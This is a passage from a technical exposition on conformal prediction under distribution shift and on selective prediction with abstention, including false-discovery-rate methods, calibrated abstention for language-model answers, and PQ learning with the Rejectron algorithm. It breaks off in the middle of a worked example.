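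In 2019 Tibshirani and co-authors showed how to restore marginal coverage when the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. Their method weights each calibration example by the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times as common the input is at test time as at calibration time. Here, each easy scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each hard scan gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the 99 calibration scans include 10 hard ones, those 10 have about half the total weight.

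The new input also gets a weight. Because its true score is unknown, the method assigns it a score of infinity as a precaution. The method then divides all weights by their sum and sets the cutoff at the smallest score where the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

To see why this works, suppose we know all n + 1 examples but not which one is the test example. Each would be equally likely if there were no shift. Under a shift, the probability that an example is the test example is proportional to its density ratio, because the test example comes from Q and the others come from P. The test score therefore behaves like a draw from the weighted scores, so it is at or below their weighted (1 − α) cutoff with probability at least 1 − α.

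A large shift can leave too little relevant calibration data to set a finite cutoff. The weights of 99 calibration scans add up to about 99, so at α = 0.1, a new scan with a ratio above about 11 has more than 10% of the total weight. No finite cutoff then reaches 90%, so the set contains every label. This is reasonable, since the calibration set holds little information about such scans.

The method has no such safeguard if Q produces inputs that P never does, because the ratio is then infinite or undefined. The theorem requires any kind of input with positive probability under Q to also have positive probability under P. If 3% of new scans show a disease pattern that was impossible before, you can't measure how the model performs on that 3% by reweighting the old scans.

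### Errors in the density ratio

The hospital seldom knows the ratio, but can estimate it from unlabeled scans by training a second classifier to tell old scans from new ones. If the old and new samples are the same size and this classifier gives a probability η that a scan is new, the estimated ratio is η/(1 − η). When η is close to 1, a small error in η changes the ratio a lot. For example, a probability of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, and 0.995 gives 199.

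Lei and Candès bound the resulting loss of marginal coverage by half the average absolute error in the ratio under P. If the hospital believes that 40% of the new scans are hard when the true share is 50%, the bound allows a loss of up to 10 percentage points. The actual loss is a tenth of the difference in coverage between easy and hard scans, so there is no loss if the cutoff covers both equally well. If it covers 98% of the easy scans and 78% of the hard ones, the hospital expects 90% coverage but gets 88%.

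Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, makes the general point that only the part of the ratio's error related to the scores affects coverage. This helps when the estimate is wrong about irrelevant features, such as the brightness of the image border. But the hospital usually can't check which features are irrelevant without labels from the new population.

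*Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating the whole ratio, which is especially hard for high-dimensional inputs such as images. The method lets the cutoff vary with the input and adds a penalty that pulls it toward a multiple of the true ratio. The penalty doesn't require knowing the ratio, because the mean squared distance under P between a function h and the ratio equals the average of h² under P, minus twice the average of h under Q, plus a constant. The hospital can estimate both averages from unlabeled scans. Coverage is then correct up to an error term, provided that the class of cutoff functions can approximate the ratio.

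If the relationship between inputs and labels also changes, a ratio that depends only on the inputs is not enough. Zhou and colleagues instead assume a small labeled sample from the new population. Calibrating on that sample restores marginal coverage, even if the model is out of date. To improve coverage on inputs where the old model has become unreliable, they use part of the sample to train an "audit" model that predicts whether the old model's answer is right, and calibrate on the rest. One version groups inputs by this prediction and aims for 90% coverage in each group. Its coverage on the unreliable inputs depends on how accurately the audit model identifies them.

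### One calibration set under shift

Even with an exact ratio, the weighted method guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. Coverage can vary more between calibration sets than it does without a shift, because a few examples may carry much of the weight. Pournaderi's preprint from September 2026 gives explicit bounds on this variation.

His main example is a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of the test population. Its density ratio is about 21, compared with 0.99 elsewhere. A calibration set of 2,000 examples would be expected to contain one member of the subgroup, which is weighted as much as 21 others. Bounds based on the largest ratio treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. This seems too pessimistic, since the shift affects only 1% of test inputs and the user already tolerates 5% errors.

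Pournaderi shows that a milder penalty is enough. The main term in his bound divides the calibration size by the average ratio over the share α of test inputs with the largest ratios. In the example, where α is 5%, this share consists of the subgroup and some ordinary inputs, and its average ratio is 5.2. If the coverage is too low by γ, the cutoff must lie below a point that doesn't depend on the calibration data. The weighted share of calibration scores below that point must then exceed its expected value by at least γ. A single standard inequality for sums of independent terms bounds the chance of such a deviation.

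For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, Pournaderi's formula requires at least about 670 calibration examples to give a finite cutoff here. If we knew only the largest ratio, it would require about 2,700.

He also proves a lower bound for every method that uses a single cutoff on the score. For some relation between scores and inputs, the coverage misses its target by at least a constant times

√((1 + χ²) · α(1 − α) / n)

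with a probability of at least one in four, once n is large enough. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which equals the average of w² under P minus 1. In the example 1 + χ² is only 1.2, compared with the 5.2 in the upper bound. The weighted cutoff itself cannot close this gap if the subgroup also has the highest scores, but Pournaderi leaves open whether another method could.

These bounds assume the ratio is known. If it is estimated, a similar bound holds, but the allowed error rate rises by an unknown amount that depends on how accurate the estimate is. More calibration data reduces the random variation in coverage but not the bias from estimating the ratio.

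### Abstaining where the distributions do not overlap

If part of Q lies far from anything in P, another option is to give no prediction set there. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) does this with kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights directly instead of estimating two densities. It looks for bounded weights on the calibration inputs that make the weighted averages of many smooth functions match their averages over the test inputs.

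They bound the coverage error by a sum of terms. One grows with the remaining mismatch between the weighted calibration inputs and the test inputs, and another allows for imperfect approximation by smooth functions. The last is proportional to 1/√ESS, where ESS, the effective sample size, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalized weights. In the example with easy and hard scans, the 99 calibration scans have an effective sample size of about 36. Forcing the weights to match test inputs that have almost no counterpart in the calibration set lowers this number, because a few calibration examples must then receive large weights.

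The bound shows why extreme weights are harmful, but it is too loose to certify a particular predictor. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is greater than 1 when the effective sample size is 36. Reducing that term to 0.05 requires an effective sample size of about 15,500.

The selective version also gives each test input a weight between 0 and 1 and chooses these together with the calibration weights. Test inputs without similar calibration inputs tend to get weights near 0. The method abstains on those, recomputes the calibration weights for the rest, and outputs sets only for them. Unlike the selective classifiers of the previous section, it can abstain on an input even if the model is confident, because it bases that decision on whether there is comparable data.

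Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested the method on five data sets for predicting molecular properties, such as toxicity or the ability to cross from the blood into the brain. They used the 15% of molecules farthest from the center of each data set as test inputs. The table shows the average absolute gap between target and actual coverage, in percentage points, for targets from 50% to 90%. CoDrug is an earlier method that estimates the two densities, here in eight dimensions.

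| Data set | No weights | CoDrug | Kernel matching | Selective kernel matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Ordinary conformal prediction failed badly on several of these sets, but its gap was below 4 points on all five when the test molecules were a random sample. Weighting by kernel matching helped on every set, and abstaining helped further.

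Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that the selective version reduces the average gap by 55% relative to CoDrug. The comparison is uneven because the selective version kept only half of the test molecules, while the other methods handled all of them. Without abstention, kernel matching reduces the average gap by about 19%. Separating the effect of better weights from that of easier molecules would require testing CoDrug on the same half.

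They also decided in advance to keep 50% of the molecules, regardless of how much the distributions overlapped. On hERG, the method abstained on half of the molecules even though ordinary conformal prediction was off by only 3.4 points. On BBB-Martins, the half it kept still had a gap of 21 points.

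## Can a conformal guarantee tell a model when to abstain?

A conformal predictor gives the hospital a set of labels for every scan, but the hospital must still decide which scans a doctor should read. An obvious rule is to accept the program's answer when the set contains one label and to call a doctor when it contains more. Even if the sets have 90% coverage, this rule does not guarantee that at most 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, because coverage is averaged over all scans, including those sent to a doctor.

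If a model abstains whenever its conformal set contains more than one label, 90% coverage doesn't guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on the cases it answers. Suppose the only labels are "normal" and "abnormal", and that of 1,000 scans, 700 get a set with one label and 300 get a set with both. At 90% coverage, 100 sets miss the true label. A set with both labels can't miss it, so all 100 are among the 700, and the selective risk is 100/700, or about 14%.

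With two labels and no empty sets, the selective risk is the share of sets that miss the true label divided by the answer rate. If only 200 of the 1,000 sets had one label, half of the accepted answers would be wrong. If only 100 did, every accepted answer would be wrong, though coverage would still be exactly 90%. With five diagnoses, sets with several labels can also miss, so the ratio is only an upper limit on the selective risk.

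In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) tried the rule on thousands of molecules, 3% of which were active against HIV. Each prediction set contained either "active" alone or both labels, and they picked the molecules with "active" alone. About 80% of the picks were inactive at 90% coverage, and more than 35% were still inactive at 99% coverage.

These numbers fit the formula. At 90% coverage, 100 of every 1,000 prediction sets miss the true label. If those misses make up 80% of the picks, there are 125 picks, and 25 of them are active. That is most of the about 30 active molecules, so the model ranks molecules quite well, but the cutoff lets in too many inactive ones. A separate cutoff for each label, as in the previous section, wouldn't help, because it would let in 10% of the 970 inactive molecules, or 97, and there are only 30 active ones.

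For numerical predictions, the matching rule is to abstain when the interval is wide. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) tested how well width predicts failure on 18 tabular data sets. It used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a wider interval than a randomly chosen success, with 0.5 equal to chance. The AUROC was 0.72 when failure meant a large error in the point prediction, but 0.38 when it meant that the interval missed the true value. Abstaining on wide intervals would therefore tend to discard inputs whose intervals contained the true value. These intervals came from neural networks without conformal calibration, but the cause is general, since widening any interval makes it more likely to contain the true value.

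### How to bound the share of wrong answers

Jin and Candès replace the prediction set with a p-value for each new input, which is small when there is strong evidence that the answer is right. They then choose a cutoff for a whole batch of inputs at once. For the hospital, the method has four steps:

1. Take n calibration scans and record the model's confidence in its top diagnosis and whether that diagnosis was right.
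2. For each of the m new scans, count the calibration scans that the model got wrong with at least as much confidence. Add 1 and divide by n + 1. The result is the p-value.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m.
4. Accept the k answers with the smallest p-values and abstain on the rest.

Step 3 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which statisticians have used since 1995 to decide which of many experimental findings to follow up. Suppose there are 99 calibration scans, of which the model got 20 wrong, and ten new scans. With α = 10%, the calculation might look like this:

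| k | Wrong calibration answers with at least as much confidence | p-value | αk/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 15 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The largest k that passes is 6, so the hospital accepts six answers and sends four scans to a doctor.

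The p-value's guarantee follows from the same rank argument that proves conformal coverage. Suppose we pool the 99 calibration scans with one new scan and rank those the model got wrong from most to least confident. If the new scan is among them, its p-value is its rank divided by 100. At most six scans can have a rank of 6 or better, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that the new answer is wrong and has a p-value of at most 0.06 is at most 6%.

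With a cutoff of 0.06, the hospital should expect to accept at most 0.6 wrong answers among the ten new scans. It accepts six, so the estimated share of wrong answers among them is at most 10%. The procedure looks for the most permissive cutoff that keeps this estimate within α. Jin and Candès prove that the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong answers among the accepted ones, is then at most α. The estimate alone doesn't establish this, because the cutoff depends on the data and all the p-values share one calibration set.

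The single-label rule corresponds to accepting every answer with a p-value of at most α. In the table it would accept seven answers, with up to one expected to be wrong, which is again 14%. The Bonferroni correction is at the opposite extreme. It uses a cutoff of α/m, which limits the chance of accepting even one wrong answer to 10%, and it would accept only two answers here. With 1,000 new scans, the hospital would need at least 9,999 calibration scans for it to accept any. On the HIV data, Jin and Candès's method had a false discovery rate almost exactly at its target and found many more active molecules than the Bonferroni correction.

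The false discovery rate is close to the selective risk for large batches but can be far from it for small ones. A batch in which the hospital accepts nothing counts as having no errors. For a batch of one scan, the procedure accepts the answer if its p-value is at most α. This is the single-label rule, so it has the same faults. Like marginal coverage, the false discovery rate is an average over calibration sets, whereas the binomial bound for selective classifiers holds with a stated confidence for the calibration set at hand.

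The decision on one scan can also depend on the others in its batch. In the table, the scan with a p-value of 0.06 gets an automatic answer, but a doctor would have to read it if the other nine scans had p-values above 0.1.

The proof requires each new scan to be exchangeable with the calibration scans, given the other new scans. Drawing the calibration examples at random from a fixed library meets this requirement, even without replacement. If chemists had instead tested the most promising molecules first, the calibration set would not be comparable to the remaining molecules.

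### When some errors are worse than others

So far, an answer has been either right or wrong. A hospital might instead assign a loss of 1 to missing a tumor and 0.2 to confusing bronchitis with pneumonia. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends the approach to any loss between 0 and 1 and bounds two different averages of the loss.

The marginal deployment risk is the average loss over all inputs, with abstentions counted as zero. To keep it at or below α, the hospital adds up the losses on all calibration scans for which the model was at least as confident as it is on the new scan. It then adds 1, the worst possible loss on the new scan, and divides by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration scans. If the result is at most α, the hospital accepts the model's answer. For example, suppose there are 99 calibration scans and α is 5%. If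 the losses add up to 3.4, the result is 0.044 and the hospital accepts the answer, but if they add up to 4.3, the result is 0.053 and the model abstains.

When every loss is 0 or 1, this is again the rule that accepts p-values up to α. The rule is sound if the hospital sets a fixed limit on the total harm from automatic answers, but it does not keep the selective risk below α.

The selective deployment risk is the average loss per accepted answer in a batch. When each loss is 0 or 1, it equals the false discovery rate. Bai and Jin control this risk by giving each new scan a nonnegative number E, called an e-value. If L is the unknown loss on that scan, the average of L × E must be at most 1, so a large E is evidence of a small loss. The hospital finds the largest k for which at least k of the m scans have E ≥ m/(αk), and accepts the answers for those k scans.

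The proof bounds each accepted scan's contribution to the average loss per accepted answer, which is L/k. Since E is at least m/(αk) for an accepted scan, L/k is at most αLE/m. The expected value of LE is at most 1 for each of the m scans, so the contributions add up to at most α in expectation. This holds however the e-values depend on one another.

The e-values rely on exchangeability, which makes each of the n + 1 scans equally likely to be the new one. If the hospital knew the new scan's loss, L, it could compute that scan's share of the total loss on all the scans. The shares add up to 1, so the new scan's share is 1/(n + 1) on average. Multiplying the share by n + 1 gives a quantity with an average of 1, and dividing that by L gives E. Bai and Jin count only scans whose confidence is above a cutoff, and because L is unknown, they use the value of L that makes E smallest. They also extend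 the method to covariate shift.

### Coverage among the accepted inputs

A hospital may also want prediction sets rather than single answers, but only for scans on which the model is reasonably confident. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) first choose which inputs to accept, then calibrate the prediction sets on those inputs.

If the hospital picks its confidence threshold using only the calibration scans, those scans affect the threshold but the new scan doesn't, so the accepted scans may not be exchangeable. Xu and colleagues therefore compute the threshold from all n + 1 scans, including the new one. This requires no labels because the threshold depends only on confidence. Swapping the new scan with a calibration scan then doesn't change which scans are accepted, so the accepted scans remain exchangeable.

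Suppose the hospital wants to accept 70% of scans. It ranks 99 calibration scans and the new one by confidence and keeps the top 70. If the new scan is among those 70, the other 69 are calibration scans. Ordinary split conformal prediction on those 69 uses the 63rd smallest score as its cutoff, which gives coverage of 63/70, or 90%, among the accepted scans.

The hospital has to repeat this calculation for every new scan. A faster version reuses one threshold for all new scans, and its guarantee holds with high probability over calibration sets. Both versions require the calibration scans and the new scan to be exchangeable before selection.

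The printed formula for the second stage appears to contain a rounding error. It allows ⌈(m + 1)α⌉ − 1 misses among m accepted calibration scans, but the rank argument requires rounding (m + 1)α down. With m = 70 and α = 10%, the formula allows seven misses, for a coverage of 63/71, or 88.7%. Rounding down allows six, for a coverage of 64/71, or 90.1%.

This method doesn't fix the single-label rule, because the 90% coverage guarantee applies to all accepted scans taken together. If the doctor then trusts only the accepted scans whose sets have one label, the misses can again be concentrated among those scans. The calibration has to account for the last selection made before someone acts on the answer.

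Other methods calibrate sets after more complicated selections. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) aim for coverage conditional on selection, including selection by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A drug company could use this to get an interval for the strength of each shortlisted molecule. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) instead limits the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value.

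### From a calibrated predictor to prediction sets

In *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (NeurIPS 2025), Casacuberta and Kanade work in the opposite direction. They start with a probability predictor, derive a rule for abstaining, and then interpret the rule's outputs as conformal sets. The method is for binary classification.

The predictor h gives each patient a probability of being ill. It must be calibrated and multiaccurate. Multiaccurate means that, for every group on a given list, the average of h over the group is close to the share of the group that is ill. The list can be very long, and its groups can overlap.

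With a tolerance ε, the rule answers "ill" if h is at least 1 − ε, answers "healthy" if h is at most ε, and abstains in between. If ε is 5%, calibration implies that at least 95% of patients with h ≥ 0.95 are ill and at least 95% of those with h ≤ 0.05 are healthy, apart from a small calibration error. So the selective risk is at most 5% plus the ratio of the calibration error to the answer rate. The single-label rule has no such bound. But the learner must first achieve calibration, whereas split conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any model.

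Casacuberta and Kanade get prediction sets by treating an answer of "ill" or "healthy" as a set containing only that label, and an abstention as the set containing both. A set then misses the true label only when the classifier gives a wrong answer, so if at most 5% of all patients get a wrong answer, the sets have at least 95% coverage.

Their bound on coverage within a group is weak for small groups. The bound is 1 − ε/p, where p is the group's share of the population. With ε = 1%, it is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 80% for a group that makes up 5% of patients, and zero for a group that makes up 1%. Any method with 99% marginal coverage has the same bound, because its misses amount to at most 1% of the population even if they all fall in one group.

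Multiaccuracy adds a limit on abstentions in each group, which ordinary conformal methods don't provide. Suppose every woman with a protein level above 0.7 is ill, every woman below 0.5 is healthy, and those in between are a mixture. A selective classifier with thresholds at 0.5 and 0.7 can then abstain in the middle range and answer without error outside it. The rule based on h abstains on women at most slightly more often than this classifier, even though h was not trained specifically for women.

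This follows if the list of groups includes "women above 0.7". Everyone in that group is ill, so h must be close to 1 on average there. The theorem assumes that the group's total shortfall from 1, divided by the size of the whole population, is at most ε²/8. Each woman in the group on whom the rule abstains has a shortfall of more than ε, so such women make up at most ε/8 of the population. The same argument gives the same bound for women below 0.5. With ε = 5%, the rule abstains on at most 1.25% of the population beyond the women in the middle range. The argument works for every group and every such pair of classifiers at once if the list contains all the combinations.

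The comparison is useful only when the available error-free classifiers are good. If 1% of labels are wrong at random at every protein level, no threshold can pick out a range in which everyone is recorded as ill. The best error-free selective classifier then always abstains, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The learner also needs an efficient way to find patterns in all the combined groups, which is a form of agnostic learning and can be computationally hard. Casacuberta and Kanade show that when there are few groups, a learner for reliable classifiers is enough, and this may be easier to build.

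If h is calibrated within each group on the list as well as overall, a hospital can also change its penalties for errors and abstentions later without retraining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.3 for abstaining on an ill patient and 0.1 for abstaining on a healthy one. The best rule then abstains when h is between 0.125 and 0.75. Casacuberta and Kanade call such a predictor a selective omnipredictor. They tested one on 10,000 synthetic examples against small decision trees trained separately for each penalty. With an abstention penalty of 0.1 for everyone, the omnipredictor answered 22% of inputs and had an average loss of 0.088. The tree answered 2.3% and had a loss of 0.098, barely better than the 0.1 from always abstaining.

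All of this requires the labeled data used to train h, or to check its calibration, to come from the same population as the patients who later receive its answers.

### Experiments on language models

A language model's answer is free text, so a prediction set of all acceptable answers would be hard to use. Selection avoids this problem because the user only decides whether to accept the answer the model has written. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies the method of Jin and Candès to this decision. "Alignment" here means only that an output passes a chosen comparison with a reference, such as a human expert's answer.

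The main experiment used 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and two language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. An answer counted as correct if it overlapped enough with a reference answer. Each of the 500 runs used up to 2,000 questions with reference answers, 70% to train a small model that predicts whether an answer is correct and 30% for calibration. The small model relied on features such as the language model's own estimate of its correctness and the agreement among 20 answers to the same question. The method then chose which answers to accept from a batch of 500 new questions.

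The false discovery rate stayed within the target at every target level tested. At a target of 5%, the method accepted about half of LLaMA's correct answers but almost none of OPT's. Without abstention, LLaMA's error rate was about 25%, so roughly 375 out of 500 answers were correct. The method accepted about 190 of those, along with about ten wrong answers, and abstained on the other 300.

Gui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that prompts the language model for the probability that its answer is correct and accepts the answer if that probability is at least 1 − α. The simpler rule exceeded the target error rate and accepted fewer correct answers. The language models were overconfident, and their estimates poorly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

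In a second experiment, a model wrote reports on chest X-rays. A report counted as correct if it agreed with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings, as judged by an automatic labeling tool. The error rate again stayed within its target, though the method accepted a smaller share of the correct reports. In both tasks, about 500 examples with references were enough for useful results. But a report counted as correct can still be wrong about two findings, and the tool can disagree with human readers.

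The guarantee requires the calibration questions to be exchangeable with the new ones, so the hospital would have to use the same language model, method of generating answers and standard of correctness for both. If it calibrated on routine X-rays and then used the model in an emergency ward, the guarantee would no longer apply.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the mix of questions, using Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from ARC Challenge and MMLU-Pro. With a single confidence threshold for all questions, a moderate change in the mix pushed the error rate over its limit in up to 47% of trials.

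The method arranges the questions in a tree, for example by subject and then by estimated difficulty, and sets a separate threshold for each group. Each threshold comes from the binomial bound that selective classifiers use, with the permitted failure probability split among the groups. The model first checks each question against the threshold for the most specific group it belongs to. If the question fails, or if that group had too little data, the model tries the next larger group, and it abstains if no threshold allows an answer.

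On ARC Challenge, the error rate stayed within the limit in all 500 trials for Qwen and Llama, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. But the answer rate was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, these models either abstained on everything or, in Llama's case, still exceeded the limit slightly. Gemma's confidence scores predicted its errors poorly, so the method abstained more often with that model.

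Dividing the data among groups requires many more calibration answers. With five groups, an error limit of 10% and an overall confidence of 95%, each group needs at least 44 answers, even if all of them are correct. Without the division, 29 would be enough for the whole population if all were correct.

The proof also has a gap, because it does not correct for the number of thresholds tried. For each group, the method tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes. Starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first one that fails would remove the need for a correction, if the hospital fixed the list in advance. Salem and colleagues do point out another weakness. Their main version calibrates the larger groups on questions left over by the smaller ones, and it uses the same data for both. The bound they prove for it has an extra error term, which was below 1%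 on average but as high as 34% in the worst case on ARC. A version that splits the data avoids this term but has fewer examples for each threshold.

With separate thresholds, the guarantee still holds when the proportions of the smallest groups change, as long as the questions within each group resemble the calibration questions. A larger group's threshold is still sensitive to the mix of questions that reach it. The guarantee also depends on the wording of the prompt, and Salem and colleagues had to recalibrate to restore it after a change in prompts.

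### When confident answers are wrong

Every method so far depends on a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied how one popular score, semantic entropy, can fail. Computing it for a question involves sampling several answers from the language model, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero.

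A model can give the same wrong answer every time, though. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's entropy was near zero for many questions, some answered correctly and others incorrectly. Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. The table shows each score's AUROC, which here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a right one.

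| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither score was best for all models. The two were only moderately correlated, so Phillips and colleagues combined them. The combination usually did better than entropy alone on three question-answering benchmarks.

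The AUROC can miss the failures that matter most. Phillips and colleagues chose the most permissive threshold that kept the error rate on held-out questions within the target, then measured the error rate on new questions. When Ministral answered biomedical questions from BioASQ, entropy-based scores led to error rates well above strict targets, and could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the model abstained on nearly everything. Adding the probe brought the error rates closer to their targets, but on the hardest benchmark, a set of medical questions, it did not reliably help semantic entropy meet them.

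A conformal method would not have made the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have zero entropy and 20% of those answers are wrong. No entropy threshold can separate the 80 wrong answers from the 320 right ones, so with a target of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would accept almost nothing. Its error guarantee would still hold, as it did for OPT at a target of 5%, but the user would have to answer nearly all the questions some other way.

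Phillips and colleagues tuned their thresholds on observed error rates without allowing for sampling error, so their method has no finite-sample guarantee. It also needs labeled questions from the same source as the new ones, to train the probe and to set the threshold. They tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. They caution that larger models may fail differently and that the results may not extend to long answers or multi-step reasoning.

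## How can a learner abstain safely when test inputs may come from anywhere?

The guarantees in the earlier sections mostly require new inputs to resemble the old ones, or to differ in a way that reweighting can correct. PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, allows any test distribution Q, including one that an opponent has chosen.

A PQ learner receives n labeled inputs from P and n unlabeled inputs from Q. It outputs a selective classifier for which two numbers should be small:

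- the share of inputs from P on which it abstains
- the share of inputs from Q that it answers and gets wrong

The learner succeeds if the two shares add up to at most ε. It must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, for every P, every Q and every true function in the hypothesis class.

Abstentions are counted on P, even though the classifier will be working on Q, because no learner can promise few abstentions on every Q. If every scan in Q comes from a new kind of machine, for example, and the training data don't determine the labels of such scans, the classifier has to abstain on all of them. Some limit is still needed, since without one a classifier that never answers would succeed. The limit on P rules out such a classifier by requiring answers on most inputs of the familiar kind.

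The limit on P also restricts abstentions on Q if the two distributions overlap. The statistical distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. If A is the set on which the classifier abstains, then

Q(A) = P(A) + [Q(A) − P(A)] ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q).

In the earlier example, 10% of scans are hard under P and 50% are hard under Q, so the distance is 0.4. A classifier that abstains on 1% of P therefore abstains on at most 41% of Q. If no input is more than Λ times as common under Q as under P, the abstention rate on Q is also at most Λ times the rate on P. Here Λ is 5, because hard scans are five times as common under Q, which gives a tighter bound of 5% of Q.

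Neither bound protects particular groups. If a training set contains few dark-skinned faces, the learner may abstain mostly on dark-skinned people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data.

### What the learner needs in advance

One of PQ learning's two assumptions about the test inputs is that P and Q share one labeling rule. If the cutoff for a disease moves from 0.62 to 0.70 while the readings stay the same, the learner can't detect the change from the unlabeled inputs, and the classifier will get most patients between the two cutoffs wrong.

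The second is that the learner has unlabeled test inputs before it decides where to abstain. Without them, it could not defend against the spammer from the first section, who repeats a single misclassified image.

The interval example shows how much access to the test inputs helps. Earlier, the learner that tolerates no errors abstained on almost every patient when the disease was rare. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 readings labeled normal, none labeled abnormal, and 1,000 new unlabeled readings. The disease range must lie in one of the gaps between neighboring normal readings. The hospital abstains in every gap that contains more than ten new readings and answers "normal" everywhere else. Any errors then fall in a single gap with at most ten new readings, so at most 1% of the new patients get a wrong answer.

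If the new readings come from the same distribution as the old ones, the probability that a given gap contains more than ten of them is about 1 in 2,000. In that case, the hospital will usually abstain in one gap or none. If 200 new readings fall into one gap, it abstains on all 200, whether an opponent or a new disease caused them.

Some applications process their inputs in batches, so the test inputs are available in advance. Others can use the method afterwards. For example, a platform that has to classify images immediately could still run the method once a day and send suspicious images to a human.

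### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class with a finite VC dimension. Despite its name, it abstains on single inputs. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the training labels.
2. Among the hypotheses that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs, leaving out those on which the algorithm already abstains.
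3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain from now on wherever they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer h(x) for all remaining inputs.

A standard training procedure can do the search in step 2 if, for any labeled data set, it finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors. The learner makes n + 1 copies of each training input with h's label, and adds each remaining test input once with the opposite of h's label. Getting one training input wrong then adds n + 1 errors, while getting every test input wrong adds at most n. The hypothesis with the fewest errors therefore agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.

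The algorithm stops after fewer than 1/ε rounds because each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs. When it stops, the remaining errors make up at most a share ε of the test inputs. The true function fits the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the true function would disagree with h on all of those, and the algorithm would have continued.

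The algorithm abstains on only a limited share of P because it never abstains on a training input, and a region that contains a large share of P is unlikely to contain none of the n training inputs. The algorithm chooses the region where it abstains after seeing the data, but it builds that region from at most about 1/ε hypotheses, so the VC dimension of the possible regions is about d/ε. By the usual d/n rule, the region's share of P is at most about d/(εn), up to logarithmic factors.

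A smaller ε thus means fewer errors on Q but more abstentions on P. The two bounds are equal when ε = d/(εn), which gives ε = √(d/n). The proven constants are large. For intervals, with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the theorem limits abstentions to 13% of P and errors to 26% of Q. With a million examples, the limits are 1.5% and 3.1%.

The argument about errors does not depend on where the test inputs came from. The guarantee therefore still holds when an opponent who knows the training data, h and the algorithm replaces any number of ordinary test inputs with others. For intervals and 10,000 examples, the classifier gets at most 7.6% of the resulting test set wrong, and the untouched inputs on which it abstains also make up at most 7.6% of that set.

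Since h and all the alternatives fit the training data, Rejectron abstains only inside the disagreement region. It answers every input the zero-error learner would and, by allowing an error rate of up to ε, often many more.

### Why a shift requires more data

Without a shift, the error shrinks as d/n. With d = 2 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, d/n is 0.02% and √(d/n) is 1.4%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can close the gap between these two rates for every class.

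Their example can be worked through with a population of 80,000 patients, exactly two of whom have a rare disease. Each hypothesis flags two patients, so the class has VC dimension 2. P draws uniformly from the whole population, and Q draws uniformly from the 400 patients in one ward, which includes both cases. After 10,000 draws from P, the learner has about a 12% chance of having seen any given patient. About 350 of the ward's patients are still unseen, most likely including both cases.

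The learner can treat these 350 patients in three ways:

- If it abstains, it abstains on 350 of 80,000 patients, or 0.44% of P.
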